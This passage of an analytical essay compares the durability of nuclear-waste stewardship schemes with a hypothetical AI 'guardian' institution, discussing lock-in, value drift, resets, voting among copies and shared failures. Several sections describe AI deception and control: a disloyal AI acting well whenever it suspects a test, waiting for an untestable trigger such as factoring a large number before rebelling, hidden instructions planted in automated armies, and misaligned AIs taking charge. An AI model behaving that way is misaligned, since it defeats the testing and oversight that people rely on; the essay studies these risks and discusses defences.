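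Sebeok expected the legend to change as it crossed languages and to lose some of its original purpose. The folklorists he consulted knew of no precedent for inventing such a tradition, apart from the curses on Egyptian tombs, which did not stop robbers. Fabbri and Bastide warned that forbidden places attract people who like a challenge. They also thought a new religion was unlikely to succeed, because so many old ones have disappeared.

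Some evidence points the other way. Patrick Nunn and Nicholas Reid (2016) collected Aboriginal stories of the sea covering land from 21 places around the Australian coast, and matched them to a rise in sea level that ended about 7,000 years ago. If they are right, people can pass on a fact about a place for most of the required 10,000 years without a priesthood. But we notice only the stories that agree with the geology, and nobody can count the ones that people forgot or garbled.

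Written warnings on site have a mixed record even over decades. In the Japanese hamlet of Aneyoshi, a stone put up after a tsunami in 1933 warns people not to build below it. The residents obeyed, and the tsunami of 2011 stopped just short of their houses. Hundreds of similar stones stand along that coast, but in many places people had built below them.

Fabbri and Bastide proposed letting people forget where the sites are but remember that such sites exist and how to detect radiation. They suggested breeding cats that change colour near radiation, and creating proverbs and myths about them so that everyone would know what a change of colour meant. This plan would not need a secretive elite, because anyone could own one of the cats. But nobody has bred such a cat, and people who had forgotten the locations couldn't repair a leaking site before the cats reacted.

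### The 100-year rules

US regulators trusted institutions less than Weinberg or Sebeok did. The Environmental Protection Agency's standards for spent fuel and other long-lived waste cover 10,000 years. A repository must have less than a one-in-ten chance of releasing more than a set amount of radioactivity in that time, and less than a one-in-1,000 chance of releasing ten times as much. Under *Assurance requirements* (2006), in the Code of Federal Regulations, operators should maintain "active institutional controls", such as guards and fences, for as long as practicable. But in their safety calculations, they can't count any benefit from those controls beyond 100 years after disposal.

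Shallow sites for low-level waste have a similar limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires the landowner or a custodial agency to control access and monitor the site, but it does not let anyone rely on these controls for more than 100 years after the owner takes over from the operator.

The regulators wanted to stop planners from making a poor site look safe by promising to watch it forever. Neither rule forecasts that institutions will end after a century. At Ciliberti's hazard rate for empires, a state has about a 71% chance of lasting 100 years, so the regulators were arguably too optimistic about the first century and too pessimistic about the second. The 100-year limit is also a matter of judgement. French regulators have accepted up to 300 years of surveillance for shallow stores of short-lived waste.

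The US rules treat markers and archives separately, as "passive" controls. J. J. Keller's *Passive institutional controls* reproduces the rule for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in New Mexico for nuclear-weapons waste. Regulators may accept that these controls make intrusion somewhat less likely, but for no more than several hundred years, and nobody may assume that they rule it out entirely.

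In 2000 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reached a similar view of old nuclear-weapons sites. The Department of Energy expected more than 100 of 144 such sites to stay too contaminated for unrestricted use. The council's committee advised the department to assume that many of the barriers and controls would eventually fail, and to plan for that. Where there was a choice, the committee preferred removing contamination to isolating it.

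Controls on land can fail quickly. In 1953 Hooker Chemical sold a filled-in waste dump at Love Canal, in New York State, to the local school board for one dollar. The deed included a warning about the buried chemicals. The board built a school there, and developers built houses around it. In 1978 the state began evacuating families. The written warning still existed, but it had almost immediately stopped affecting how people used the land.

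### Markers in the New Mexico desert

WIPP lies in a bed of salt about 650 metres underground, in a region where companies drill for oil and gas. The main worry is therefore a drilling crew that doesn't know about the waste. Around 1990, Sandia National Laboratories asked four teams of four experts from the physical, social and political sciences to imagine the societies that might live near the site over the next 10,000 years. The teams considered how people might break in by drilling, tunnelling or excavation, and estimated the probabilities of different futures and of accidental intrusion. Much depended on whether a government would keep control of the site and whether people would preserve the records.

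Another 13 experts, in two teams, then worked on markers. They had to judge how long a marker would stand and whether someone who found it would understand it. Stonehenge has stood for some 4,500 years, but nobody is sure what it was for. One team sketched fields of giant stone thorns and other menacing landscapes, meant to frighten people who could not read. Such a monument might also draw tourists and treasure hunters. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), Sebeok's task force had already advised against using precious materials in markers because people would steal them. The Department of Energy later chose a plainer design, with a high earth bank, granite pillars, buried rooms of information and messages in seven languages.

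The experts' probabilities were careful guesses that no one can check for thousands of years. For the official calculation, the regulators used a simpler method and told the department to assume that people would go on drilling at the average rate of the previous century. In the department's 1996 application, this came to 46.8 deep boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years, or about five or six through the waste itself. The department also asked to assume that markers and records would prevent nearly all such drilling for several centuries. The regulators refused, but they approved WIPP in 1998 because the calculated releases stayed within the limits even if people missed or ignored every warning and drilled into the waste several times.

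### Rolling stewardship

Supporters of "rolling stewardship" want each generation to watch the waste, repair or replace the containers, and pass it all to the next with the knowledge and money to continue. They reject the idea of a store that people can safely forget. They say the waste must stay retrievable, so that people can move it if a site goes wrong or treat it if someone finds a better method. Gordon Edwards of the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a leading advocate, has suggested a formal changing of the guard about every 20 years.

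Their best argument is that experts have been wrong about burial. Between 1967 and 1978, German operators put about 126,000 containers of low- and intermediate-level waste in Asse II, a former salt mine. Water has been leaking in since at least 1988, and a 2013 law requires the operator to remove the waste. Removing it will be slow and expensive, but it would be impossible if nobody remembered the waste was there.

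The case against relying on custom is that 10,000 years would require about 500 handovers, one every 20 years. The builders of Japan's Ise shrine have traditionally replaced its main buildings every 20 years since 690, which keeps the skills alive, but they stopped for more than a century during the civil wars of the 15th and 16th centuries. The shrine recovered because the gap did no serious harm, whereas neglected containers of waste would corrode.

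War can also interrupt custody without warning. In February 2022 Russian troops occupied the Chernobyl site in Ukraine, which holds more than 20,000 used fuel assemblies. The staff on duty worked for over three weeks before most of them could go home, and the site lost its outside power supply for several days. Although the institution running the site was barely functioning, the fuel did not overheat, because it had already been cooling for over 20 years and no longer needed pumps to stay safe.

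Some governments have chosen custody for a limited time. The Netherlands, which already depends on permanent care of its dikes, keeps its most dangerous waste in a thick-walled building for at least 100 years before it decides on final disposal. The operator painted the building orange and plans to repaint it a paler shade every 20 years, until it is white, to show the waste losing its heat. This is the kind of handover ritual Edwards wants, but it needs to be repeated only about five times.

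### Onkalo and the records

Finland has gone furthest with permanent burial. On 22 October 2026 its government granted an operating licence to Onkalo, the world's first permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel. According to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026), workers will seal the fuel in copper canisters, lower them into holes in bedrock 1.9 billion years old, fill the tunnels with clay and close them with concrete plugs. After about 100,000 years the fuel should be no more radioactive than the uranium ore it came from. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that the tunnels are 400 to 450 metres down.

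The repository is not yet in use. The nuclear regulator still has to inspect it, and the operating company, Posiva, has given no starting date, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva must also submit a new safety assessment within ten years. It expects to bury about 3,300 canisters, continuing until the 2120s. It will then fill and close the repository, and responsibility for the fuel will pass to the state.

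So even a store designed to work without a guardian needs one for about the first century, roughly as long as Finland has been independent. A typical listed company would have about a 0.3% chance of lasting that long, but Posiva belongs to two power companies that have to deal with their own waste, and the state backs them. Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, named the stability of Finnish society as one of the conditions for getting the licence.

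Posiva must preserve the essential records for the state. From 2011 to 2018, the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body based in Paris, ran a project on how to preserve such records for much longer. Its members recommended using many methods at once, including museums, local traditions, land registers, markers and archives in several countries, so that no single failure would erase the memory of a repository. They also recommended that each repository have a short summary for general readers, with copies in many places, and a larger set of essential technical records.

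This approach uses Sebeok's redundancy without his priesthood or false legend. The agency wanted later people to be able to make informed decisions about the site, which they can't do if a false legend is keeping them away. The repository should stay safe even if people forget it, but the agency saw no reason to encourage that.

### Passive safety or a guardian

A guarded store of nuclear waste is in danger whenever its guardians stop work, so anything that threatens the institution running it also threatens the store. A sealed repository survives revolutions and bankruptcies, but a mistake in its design may go unnoticed until the harm is done. Some Swedish researchers, for example, think copper corrodes faster in oxygen-free water than the designers of the copper waste canisters assumed. In 2018 a Swedish court asked for more evidence on this before it would support a repository that would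 use them. The government approved the project in 2022, after further study, and the Finnish regulator has also accepted the design. If the critics are proved right centuries after closure, the outcome will depend on whether anyone is still monitoring the site and able to dig up the canisters.

Planners can combine human guardians with physical barriers, and the US rules do. They require natural and engineered barriers, monitoring for as long as it is useful, and a design that keeps most of the waste retrievable for a reasonable time. Guardians watch the site in the early years, when people are most likely to discover a construction fault, but safety does not depend on them after that.

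This approach would be harder for a guardian AI to copy. Buried waste stays where people put it and becomes less radioactive, but knowledge of how to engineer a pathogen can spread and does not weaken with time. People who want to misuse that knowledge can also adapt to whatever barrier they meet. Some protection could still be passive, or nearly so. A dismantled warhead stays harmless unless someone rebuilds it, and good air filters in buildings would slow a new disease as long as someone kept replacing them.

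The founders of a guardian could also use the regulators' method. They would keep the guardian for as long as it worked well, but judge humanity's safety as if the guardian would vanish after 100 years. WIPP passed that kind of test because salt would hold most of the waste after the guards had gone. Nobody has yet found anything that would contain engineered pathogens in the same way after a guardian had gone.

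## Which causes of failure could an AI guardian escape?

An AI guardian could in principle escape most of what ended human institutions, including rivals, old age, disruptive inventions and disloyal supporters. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, written in 2022 by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case for this. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and they don't assume superintelligence.

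Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution run by such AI could pursue its founders' goals for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They go through four reasons why governments have been unstable and explain why each might stop applying. They don't say the list is complete, and they offer it only to show that past instability is not strong evidence against future stability.

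### Four causes that might lapse

Foreign enemies have ended many states, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years. A world government would have no foreign enemies. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that people could set one up if enough of the world wanted to. They add that doing so hasn't been technically possible for long, so we can't infer much from the fact that nobody has.

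Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes one way a world government might form without a treaty. The first project to build AGI might use it to reach superintelligence quickly, automate nearly the whole economy and disarm everyone else before they could catch up. But other countries might prevent this by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make computer chips. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, lists much the same causes of instability and thinks technology could remove nearly all of them. He is less sure about competition between societies, because governments made up of AIs could still attack one another. He thinks this competition might end if one side gained a huge lead, if the powers divided up territory between them, or if defence became much easier than attack. Even then, based on the earlier figures for conquest, removing rivals alone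 would add centuries to a guardian's expected life, not millions of years.

Ageing and death should be less of a threat to an AI guardian, since software doesn't age and people can keep copies of it in many places. It is less clear how much this would help. Econlib's *What the Future* (2005) quotes Bryan Caplan's view that for totalitarian states "succession is the key to longevity". But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because Caplan is talking about whether a regime keeps its ideology and Sandberg about how long one person rules. Caplan's point matters more for a guardian, which has to keep its purpose as well as its position.

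A guardian might also have successors, because engineers will want to replace it with better versions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might commit itself to restraint with advanced AI, notes that AI systems already help to develop the next ones. Steering one system's behaviour is difficult, and making that behaviour last across many generations would presumably be harder. A guardian would avoid the succession problem only if nobody upgraded it, or if every version could reliably check the next.

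New technologies can change which values win. Farming brought people together in large groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end if society reached "technological maturity", when it has invented every major technology. Finnveden and colleagues think it could end much earlier. An invention that favours one faction's values matters only if the factions are fairly evenly matched, and no such advantage would let a powerless group defeat a guardian with any number of loyal AIs.

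They do describe a case in which an institution's aims conflict. Suppose it wants to stay in power, obey the wishes of some population and avoid interfering with what those people believe. If a new technology leads the people to want a different institution, the existing one has to give up one of these aims. Most people would probably want a guardian to have all three, so a guardian that respected all three aims would be less secure than one that didn't.

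The last cause is rebellion. Most of the dictators in Svolik's count fell to coups, and a coup needs people inside the regime to take part or stand aside. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, explains that even dictators depend on supporters who can abandon them. A fully loyal army of robots would end that dependence. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that automated armies could make coups more likely, because someone who had planted a secret instruction in the software might be able to take over the whole force.

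An uprising against loyal security forces would need people to gather weapons or build a rival organisation without the guardian noticing. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme precaution of having one AI watch each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly comparable to a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. Even at the slowest of those rates, the cost would fall below $20 trillion a year after 20 years. Finnveden and colleagues think far less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the guardian could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for parts of space that it didn't control.

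### Storing the mandate

A guardian that was safe from rivals, death and rebels could still fail if its own goals changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that religions and political systems have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy their scriptures and constitutions without altering them. Computers copy far more accurately than scribes because they can correct their own errors.

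The simplest way to protect data is to store several copies of every bit and regularly reset each copy to the majority value. In the online discussion of Forethought's paper, Finnveden calculated how well this would protect a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years, using a published error rate for ordinary computer memory and assuming a daily reset.

| Copies of each bit | Result after a billion years |
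|---|---|
| 1 | Each bit has only a 0.4% chance of staying correct throughout |
| 3 | A million or more errors in the petabyte |
| 5 | A 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

Extra copies on the same machine won't help if an earthquake destroys the machine, so Finnveden added backup sites. Suppose there are five, each with a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day, and that someone always replaces lost data within a day. The chance that the data survives for a billion years is then about 99.96%. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage, which would be cheap for a few crucial files. The plan requires a working civilisation to supply electricity and replace old hardware.

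A perfect copy of a text may not be much use if its readers come to interpret it differently, as monks did with the Rule of St Benedict even though they kept its wording. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think about a new technology. They propose that an institution's founders discuss difficult cases with an AI at length until it understands what they mean, and then preserve the AI along with the text. MacAskill compares this to replacing the US Supreme Court with the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, who could explain what they had meant by the constitution.

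### Waking an unchanged copy

A working guardian has to learn, and learning might change what it wants. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so new experiences can change them. If an AI's values are similar, a guardian that has worked for 300 years may no longer agree with its stored copy.

The proposed remedy is to consult the stored copy of the original system, which has had no chance to drift. Suppose the guardian has to decide whether a new way of making proteins counts as one of the weapons its mandate bans. It could start up several fresh copies, give each a different summary of the facts with the arguments in a different order, and have them compare their conclusions. If their answers depended on the order of the arguments, that would be a sign that something had gone wrong. It would also be a bad sign if the fresh copies, after hearing the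 serving guardian's reasons, were sure it had broken a rule they never wanted broken.

If the copies still couldn't agree, a cautious institution could choose an option that was safe but not the best, and keep its systems away from the argument that had caused the disagreement. It could even stop all philosophical research, or all technological progress, so that no unfamiliar questions came up.

This remedy would probably work best in the early years. A copy from the founders' time would need only a short briefing to judge a case in year 20, but it might have to learn a whole new science to judge one in year 5,000. Learning what it needs to judge a case could also change the copy's values, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. Using several copies and varying what they learn reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

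### Testing, supervision and votes

Most of a guardian's work would be routine, and the institution could often reset the systems doing it to a state it had already tested thoroughly. Some jobs need months or years of accumulated knowledge, which a reset would erase. Copies that knew less about the work could supervise those jobs. They might not be able to tell whether every step was right, but they could block anything that looked catastrophic.

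Testers could also put an AI through thousands of simulated emergencies to see how it behaved, resetting it each time so that it didn't remember the earlier ones. This wouldn't work with people, because a general who had taken part in one fake coup would be suspicious of the next. A disloyal AI might still behave well whenever it suspected a test, but Finnveden and colleagues reply that testers at least as capable as the AI could spot any clue that would give the test away. They also hope that testers will be able to read an AI's goals directly from its internal computations, though they are unsure how far this will be possible.

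Testers can't simulate every situation. For example, nobody knows how to find the two prime factors of certain very large numbers, but a computer can check a proposed answer instantly. A disloyal AI could wait to rebel until it saw the right factors, which no tester could produce in advance. The suggested defence is to supervise the system closely whenever it meets something the testers could not have produced.

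Majority votes among copies of the guardian can make random errors rare. Suppose each copy independently makes the wrong decision once in 1,000 cases. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two copies err. There are three possible pairs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of erring together, so the majority is wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, at least three must err. There are ten possible trios, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of erring together, so the majority is wrong about once in 100 million cases. The table shows how many errors to expect if the guardian makes one important decision a day.

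| Copies voting | Chance that the majority is wrong | Errors in 200 years | Errors in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 73 | 3,650 |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 0.2 | 11 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0007 | 0.04 |

No human committee could match the bottom row. But the calculation assumes that the copies make errors independently, and copies of the same system may well share its faults.

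### How sure the argument's supporters are

Finnveden and colleagues call the arguments for preserving values and for defending a dominant institution "solid", although they have some doubts about cybersecurity. They are "somewhat less certain" that AI systems would faithfully carry out the stored values. Their best guess is that, more likely than not, an institution could get rid of practically all internal drift if it wanted to.

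They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve that by letting everything stagnate. Lasting for trillions of years would require leaving Earth, and perhaps surviving an encounter with aliens. If no aliens interfere, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for that long. They say their arguments fairly robustly support at least a 20% chance that it is feasible.

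All of this concerns what people could build and doesn't predict what they will build. Finnveden and colleagues also assume that researchers can solve the alignment problem, which is how to give an advanced AI the goals its designers intend. They expect that enough time and effort would solve it, but Finnveden wrote in the online discussion that it still looked hard in a realistic scenario with limited time. If nobody solves it and AI keeps getting more powerful, they think AIs with the wrong goals could end up in charge. A guardian with the wrong goals would have failed from the start, and its durability would make things worse.

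The builders' doubt about drift matters much more than the tiny error rates in the tables. Suppose they have solved alignment and there is a 60% chance that they have also eliminated drift. If they have, only natural disasters remain, at a rate of about 0.0001% a year. This rate is based on Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-10,000 chance per century that a natural disaster ends civilisation for good. If they haven't, suppose the guardian is as fragile as one of Ciliberti's empires. Across both cases, the guardian has about an 80% chance of lasting 200 years and a 59% chance of lasting 10,000. Better evidence about drift could change both figures a great deal, though better data storage would hardly affect them.

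Finnveden and colleagues think an AI civilisation could survive many disasters that would kill people. If an asteroid threw up enough dust to block the sun for years, for example, machines with nuclear power could keep running. This would count as survival for most institutions, but a guardian that outlived humanity would have failed to protect it.

Stagnation has a similar drawback. A guardian that had stopped all new thinking might last a very long time, but it would be poorly prepared for a danger its founders hadn't imagined. One reader of the paper objected that whether lock-in is feasible matters less than how much of the future's potential value it would sacrifice, since a method that sacrificed 99% of that value would hardly be worth using.

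### MacAskill on persistent path dependence

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) accepts most of this argument and asks whether events in our lifetimes could permanently affect how good the future is. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. He uses the comparison to answer the common objection that history has always been in flux, so the effects of anything we do now will eventually fade.

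The comparison shows only that flux can end. MacAskill also argues that people who wanted to control the future have failed partly because they died, couldn't choose the next generation's values and couldn't build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. Advanced AI could remove all three limits. Rulers could live indefinitely, perhaps as software. They could also design AI citizens, and possibly human children, to approve of the regime, which would leave little need for surveillance.

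That would make a guardian extremely secure but would also remove a way for people to notice and correct its mistakes. MacAskill worries that moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without their elders' views. Many of the changes that ended human institutions were improvements, and a guardian that could prevent such changes would prevent those improvements too.

MacAskill also argues that rulers wouldn't need permanent control from the beginning. They might be secure for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk falls from one period to the next. If rulers have a 90% chance of keeping control through each period, their chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, is only 35%, and it falls towards zero as more periods are added. If the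 chance of failure halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing control.

This is a problem for Goertzel's plan to have an AI Nanny hand over power after 200 years. *AGI and World Government* likewise prefers a temporary arrangement, which countries would renegotiate after a fixed number of years. But anyone who controlled a guardian during its term would have time, and probably a motive, to make the next term easier to get.

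MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of the fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. In a summary of Forethought's paper *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration in AI progress) will begin within ten years. These are personal judgements, and he says he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen. They also cover any lasting influence on the future, so they aren't estimates of how long a particular guardian would survive.

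### Which theories of decay weaken

Most of the theories of internal decay depend on people dying, handing over power or wanting things for themselves. The table shows how far each theory would still apply if the guardian were a set of copied AIs with the goals its founders intended.

| Theory | What the guardian could lack | How much the theory weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Polybius | Heirs who never knew the danger | A great deal |
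| Ibn Khaldun | Generations that lose their solidarity | A great deal |
| Olson | Members who profit at the institution's expense | A lot inside the guardian, less in the society around it |
| Turchin | Ambitious candidates for scarce posts | A lot inside the guardian, less in the society around it |
| Kemp | Rulers who want wealth and status | A lot inside the guardian, less in the society around it |
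| Organisational ecology | Habits that nobody can erase | Somewhat, because resets remove habits but not rules |
| Michels | Leaders with private interests | Little, because the need for experts remains |
| Tainter | Nothing essential | Hardly at all |

The evidence is better for the top two rows than for the next three. Computers already copy information without ageing, so a guardian could plausibly keep its founders' memory of the danger. There is less evidence that an AI could lack private ambition. Finnveden and colleagues note that most people who work for an institution also want things like survival and status, and that designers might be able to leave such desires out of an AI. That depends on solving alignment, which nobody has yet done for a system this powerful.

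Even an AI guardian with no agency problems would escape only part of the risk that old institutions faced. If the Benedictine abbeys had never had agency problems and everything else had stayed the same, their half-life would have been about 570 years instead of about 385.

Olson, Turchin and Kemp also describe causes of failure that arise among the people an institution governs. Under an AI guardian, people would still form lobbies and compete for rank, and a guardian that took instructions from them would be vulnerable to both. It could protect itself by ignoring them, but then it would be even less accountable than the party leaders Michels described.

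## Which causes of failure would remain or be new?

An AI guardian could still become too complicated to repair. It could also fail in ways that human institutions mostly avoid, because its members would be copies of one another. Resets and votes have been proposed to correct drift, but resets erase what the guardian has learned, and votes can't correct a mistake that every copy makes.

### Complexity and software rot

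Tainter's theory that complexity eventually uses more resources than it returns doesn't depend on people being selfish or mortal, so it could apply to a guardian. The economist Robin Hanson has a similar theory about software. In an essay on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he contrasts simple machines with systems that adapt, which decay in a way he calls rot. An owner can keep a car running indefinitely by replacing worn parts. But a firm, a legal system or a large program adapts by changing how its parts fit together, and the result rarely has parts that someone could replace separately.

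Size matters because doubling the number of parts in a program roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might affect each other, from 4,950 pairs with 100 parts to 19,900 with 200. Programmers try to slow rot by "refactoring", or reorganising the code without changing what it does. Hanson thinks this stops rot only in small, simple systems, in stable surroundings or at enormous cost. According to Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, he is also sceptical of total rewrites, because the old system keeps changing while programmers build the new one. A guardian would be especially hard to replace, because it couldn't stop work during the change.

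The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees with Hanson. In *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*, Lemire (2015) argues that old programs fail because the computers around them change and nobody updates them. If he is right, builders have reason to keep updating a guardian, because one that its founders froze to protect its values would gradually stop working. But if Hanson's explanation is correct, each update would make the next one harder, which is a reason to make fewer of them.

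Lemire's best example is Linux, the core of an operating system. Linus Torvalds wrote it for one type of personal computer, and after decades of changes it runs much of the internet and is the basis for Android phones. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that such systems last because their basic architecture suits a problem that stays much the same. Programmers can then keep adding what he calls content, the parts they can change without disturbing the rest. On this view, a guardian could easily add a new virus to its watch list, but a kind of danger its founders never imagined might require a new architecture.

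Hanson's reply is hard to test, because after the fact we can nearly always say that a long-lived program kept its architecture. Linux also dates only from 1991. Engineers at Google describe software that they expect to last for decades, with tens of thousands of engineers working on it. That fits Hanson's exception for systems that get enormous amounts of redesign, and a superintelligence could presumably do far more redesign than Google. But no software is old enough to show whether redesign can keep a system working for centuries.

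Hanson also includes firms and empires among the systems that rot, and says that most complex systems become more likely to die as they age. The evidence on firms and empires is mixed. Old firms might be rotting while their size or wealth protects them, but Hanson's essay has no data to show this.

### Hanson's objections to lock-in

Hanson's dispute with Karnofsky over lock-in was about competition, not rot. By Karnofsky's account, Hanson expected competition to keep the world changing and eventually fill it with beings who do almost nothing but work. Karnofsky accepts that this could happen, but says it would make the long-run future predictable in its own way. He also calls lock-in one of the weak points in his case for this century's importance. A singleton would have no rival societies, so the objection about competition wouldn't apply to it, but the objection about rot would.

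In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that immortality doesn't produce stable values. He is reviewing *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in which MacAskill argues that advanced AI systems could copy themselves onto new machines forever and so keep a ruling ideology in place for as long as civilisation lasts. Hanson replies that firms, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, and that software is immortal too but "consistently rots".

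These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Firms and nations change their values partly because new people join them, which an AI guardian could avoid. Software has changed purpose mostly because its owners rewrote it. Hanson's more serious doubt is whether an AI's values would be a separate part of its mind that could stay the same while other parts changed.

### Learning without changing

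If designers could store a guardian's goals in a separate file, ordinary error correction would keep the file intact no matter what the guardian learned. But the guardian would still have to interpret the file. How it followed an order to protect humans would depend on what it counted as human, and it might revise that definition if people began copying their minds into computers.

If the values are instead spread throughout the system, the guardian needs resets or fresh copies to undo any drift. Hanson guessed that human minds running as software, which he calls "ems", would similarly become fragile after a few centuries of experience, and that copies of freshly scanned young people would have to replace them. An institution that replaces its minds this way might last even if every mind in it eventually deteriorates.

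Hanson also points out that generalist species seem to have stayed adaptable for eons, even though each animal ages. He infers that evolution has sacrificed a great deal to keep some level of the system free of rot. Those sacrifices include the deaths of huge numbers of individuals that adapt badly. A sole guardian couldn't stay adaptable this way, because there would be only one of it and a single failure might be fatal to everyone.

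Fresh copies also have to catch up. Suppose a copy from the founders' time needs one day of study for every year since. By year 3,650, a guardian that reset itself every ten years would spend all its time catching up. Faster computers would shorten the study but wouldn't reduce the amount of new material.

The guardian could avoid this by updating the stored copy, say every 20 years, which would mean 500 updates over 10,000 years. If each update had a 0.1% chance of letting in a harmful change, the chance that none did would be 61%. Small changes could also add up. Each version might approve the next, even though the first would have rejected the last. Asking the original copy to approve every update would prevent this only if it understood the new material, so it would still have to do all that studying.

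### Mistakes that every copy makes

Voting helps much less once the copies share even a few mistakes. Let c be the chance that all of them get a particular decision wrong together, and let v be the chance that a majority gets it wrong through separate, unrelated mistakes. The chance of a wrong decision is then:

c + (1 − c) × v

Adding voters pushes v towards zero but leaves c unchanged. However many copies vote, the error rate can't fall below c.

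The table again uses the example of a guardian that makes one important decision a day by a vote of five copies, each wrong once in 1,000 cases. It shows what happens if all five share some of those mistakes.

| Share of a copy's mistakes that all copies make | c | Errors in 200 years | Errors in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million | 0.07 | 4 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.7 | 37 |
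| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 365 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 73 | 3,650 |

If one mistake in 100 is common to all the copies, the guardian makes about 1,000 times as many errors as it would if the copies made mistakes independently. Not every error would be a catastrophe, but if all the copies make the same mistake, none of them is likely to notice it afterwards.

Computers that run the same software can fail together. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after lift-off because its guidance software could not handle a number that large. The backup computer ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The faulty code came from Ariane 4, where it had caused no trouble because that rocket's flight path never produced such a large number. A guardian's copies might likewise agree and be right for centuries, then all be wrong when conditions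 changed.

Using AI systems designed by different teams makes shared failures less likely, but by less than one might hope. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs that students had written separately from the same specification. The programs were very reliable, but in a million trials, two or more of them failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain. People tend to find the same parts of a problem hard. AI systems that learn from much the same data may be even more alike.

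Testing can put an upper limit on c, but only for the situations tested. To be 95% confident that c is below one in a million, testers would need about three million varied trials without a shared error. A computer could simulate that many trials, but the results would not cover situations that nobody had thought to simulate, where a shared blind spot is most likely to matter.

### Could the copies form factions?

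Using several designs creates another problem, because systems from different teams may have slightly different values. Even identical copies could come to disagree if they divided the work. A copy that had spent decades tracking engineered viruses would know far more about viruses than about missiles, and it might honestly conclude that viruses deserved more of the guardian's computing power. Copies that specialized in missiles might conclude the opposite, even if neither side wanted anything for itself. Each side would control the information that others needed to judge its claims, much like the experts in Michels's parties.

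Competition could make this worse. Hanson's review of MacAskill describes how competition among evolving entities might favor the values that spread best, without anyone choosing them. This could also happen inside a guardian that made extra copies of whichever systems seemed to perform well. Suppose one copy in 1,000 is slightly better at winning resources, and its type multiplies 1% faster each year than the rest. That type would make up half of all copies after about 700 years, even if it was no better at protecting anyone.

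There are several ways to limit such factions. Copies with the same final goals would disagree mainly about facts, so they could pool their evidence or ask a fresh copy to judge. They might also be able to inspect one another's memories, which would remove much of the mistrust that keeps human factions going. And the guardian could make new copies only from a tested original, which would stop any one type from spreading. These methods would work less well if learning had changed the specialists' goals. Nobody has run a large group of AIs together for decades, so the risk of factions is more speculative than the risk of shared faults, which engineers have already seen in simpler machines.

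### The silence of success

Unlike the keepers of a dike, who learn something from every winter storm, an AI guardian learns less about how well it is doing the better it does its job.

A century without a catastrophe hardly helps to tell a good guardian from a mediocre one. For example, a danger might cause a catastrophe in 1% of years if nobody guarded against it. The founders might believe their guardian stops 99% of these catastrophes when it stops only 80%. The chance of a century without a catastrophe would be 99% if the founders were right, and 82% at the true rate. Even 1,000 years without one would be less than seven times as likely at the founders' rate as at the true rate.

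Drills are much more informative, at least about dangers somebody has imagined. If an independent team tried 100 times to smuggle a harmless imitation virus past a guardian that caught only 80% of attempts, the team would almost certainly succeed at least once. The guardian could also count the real plots it stopped, but not those it missed, and there might be few plots to count if it deterred people well.

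Even if the guardian kept a perfect record of the original danger, the people living under it would forget. After several quiet centuries, they might see a costly surveillance system that, as far as they could tell, had never been needed. They might cut its budget if they controlled it, but without that control they would have no way to correct a guardian that really had become unnecessary.

### Failure rates of today's AI agents

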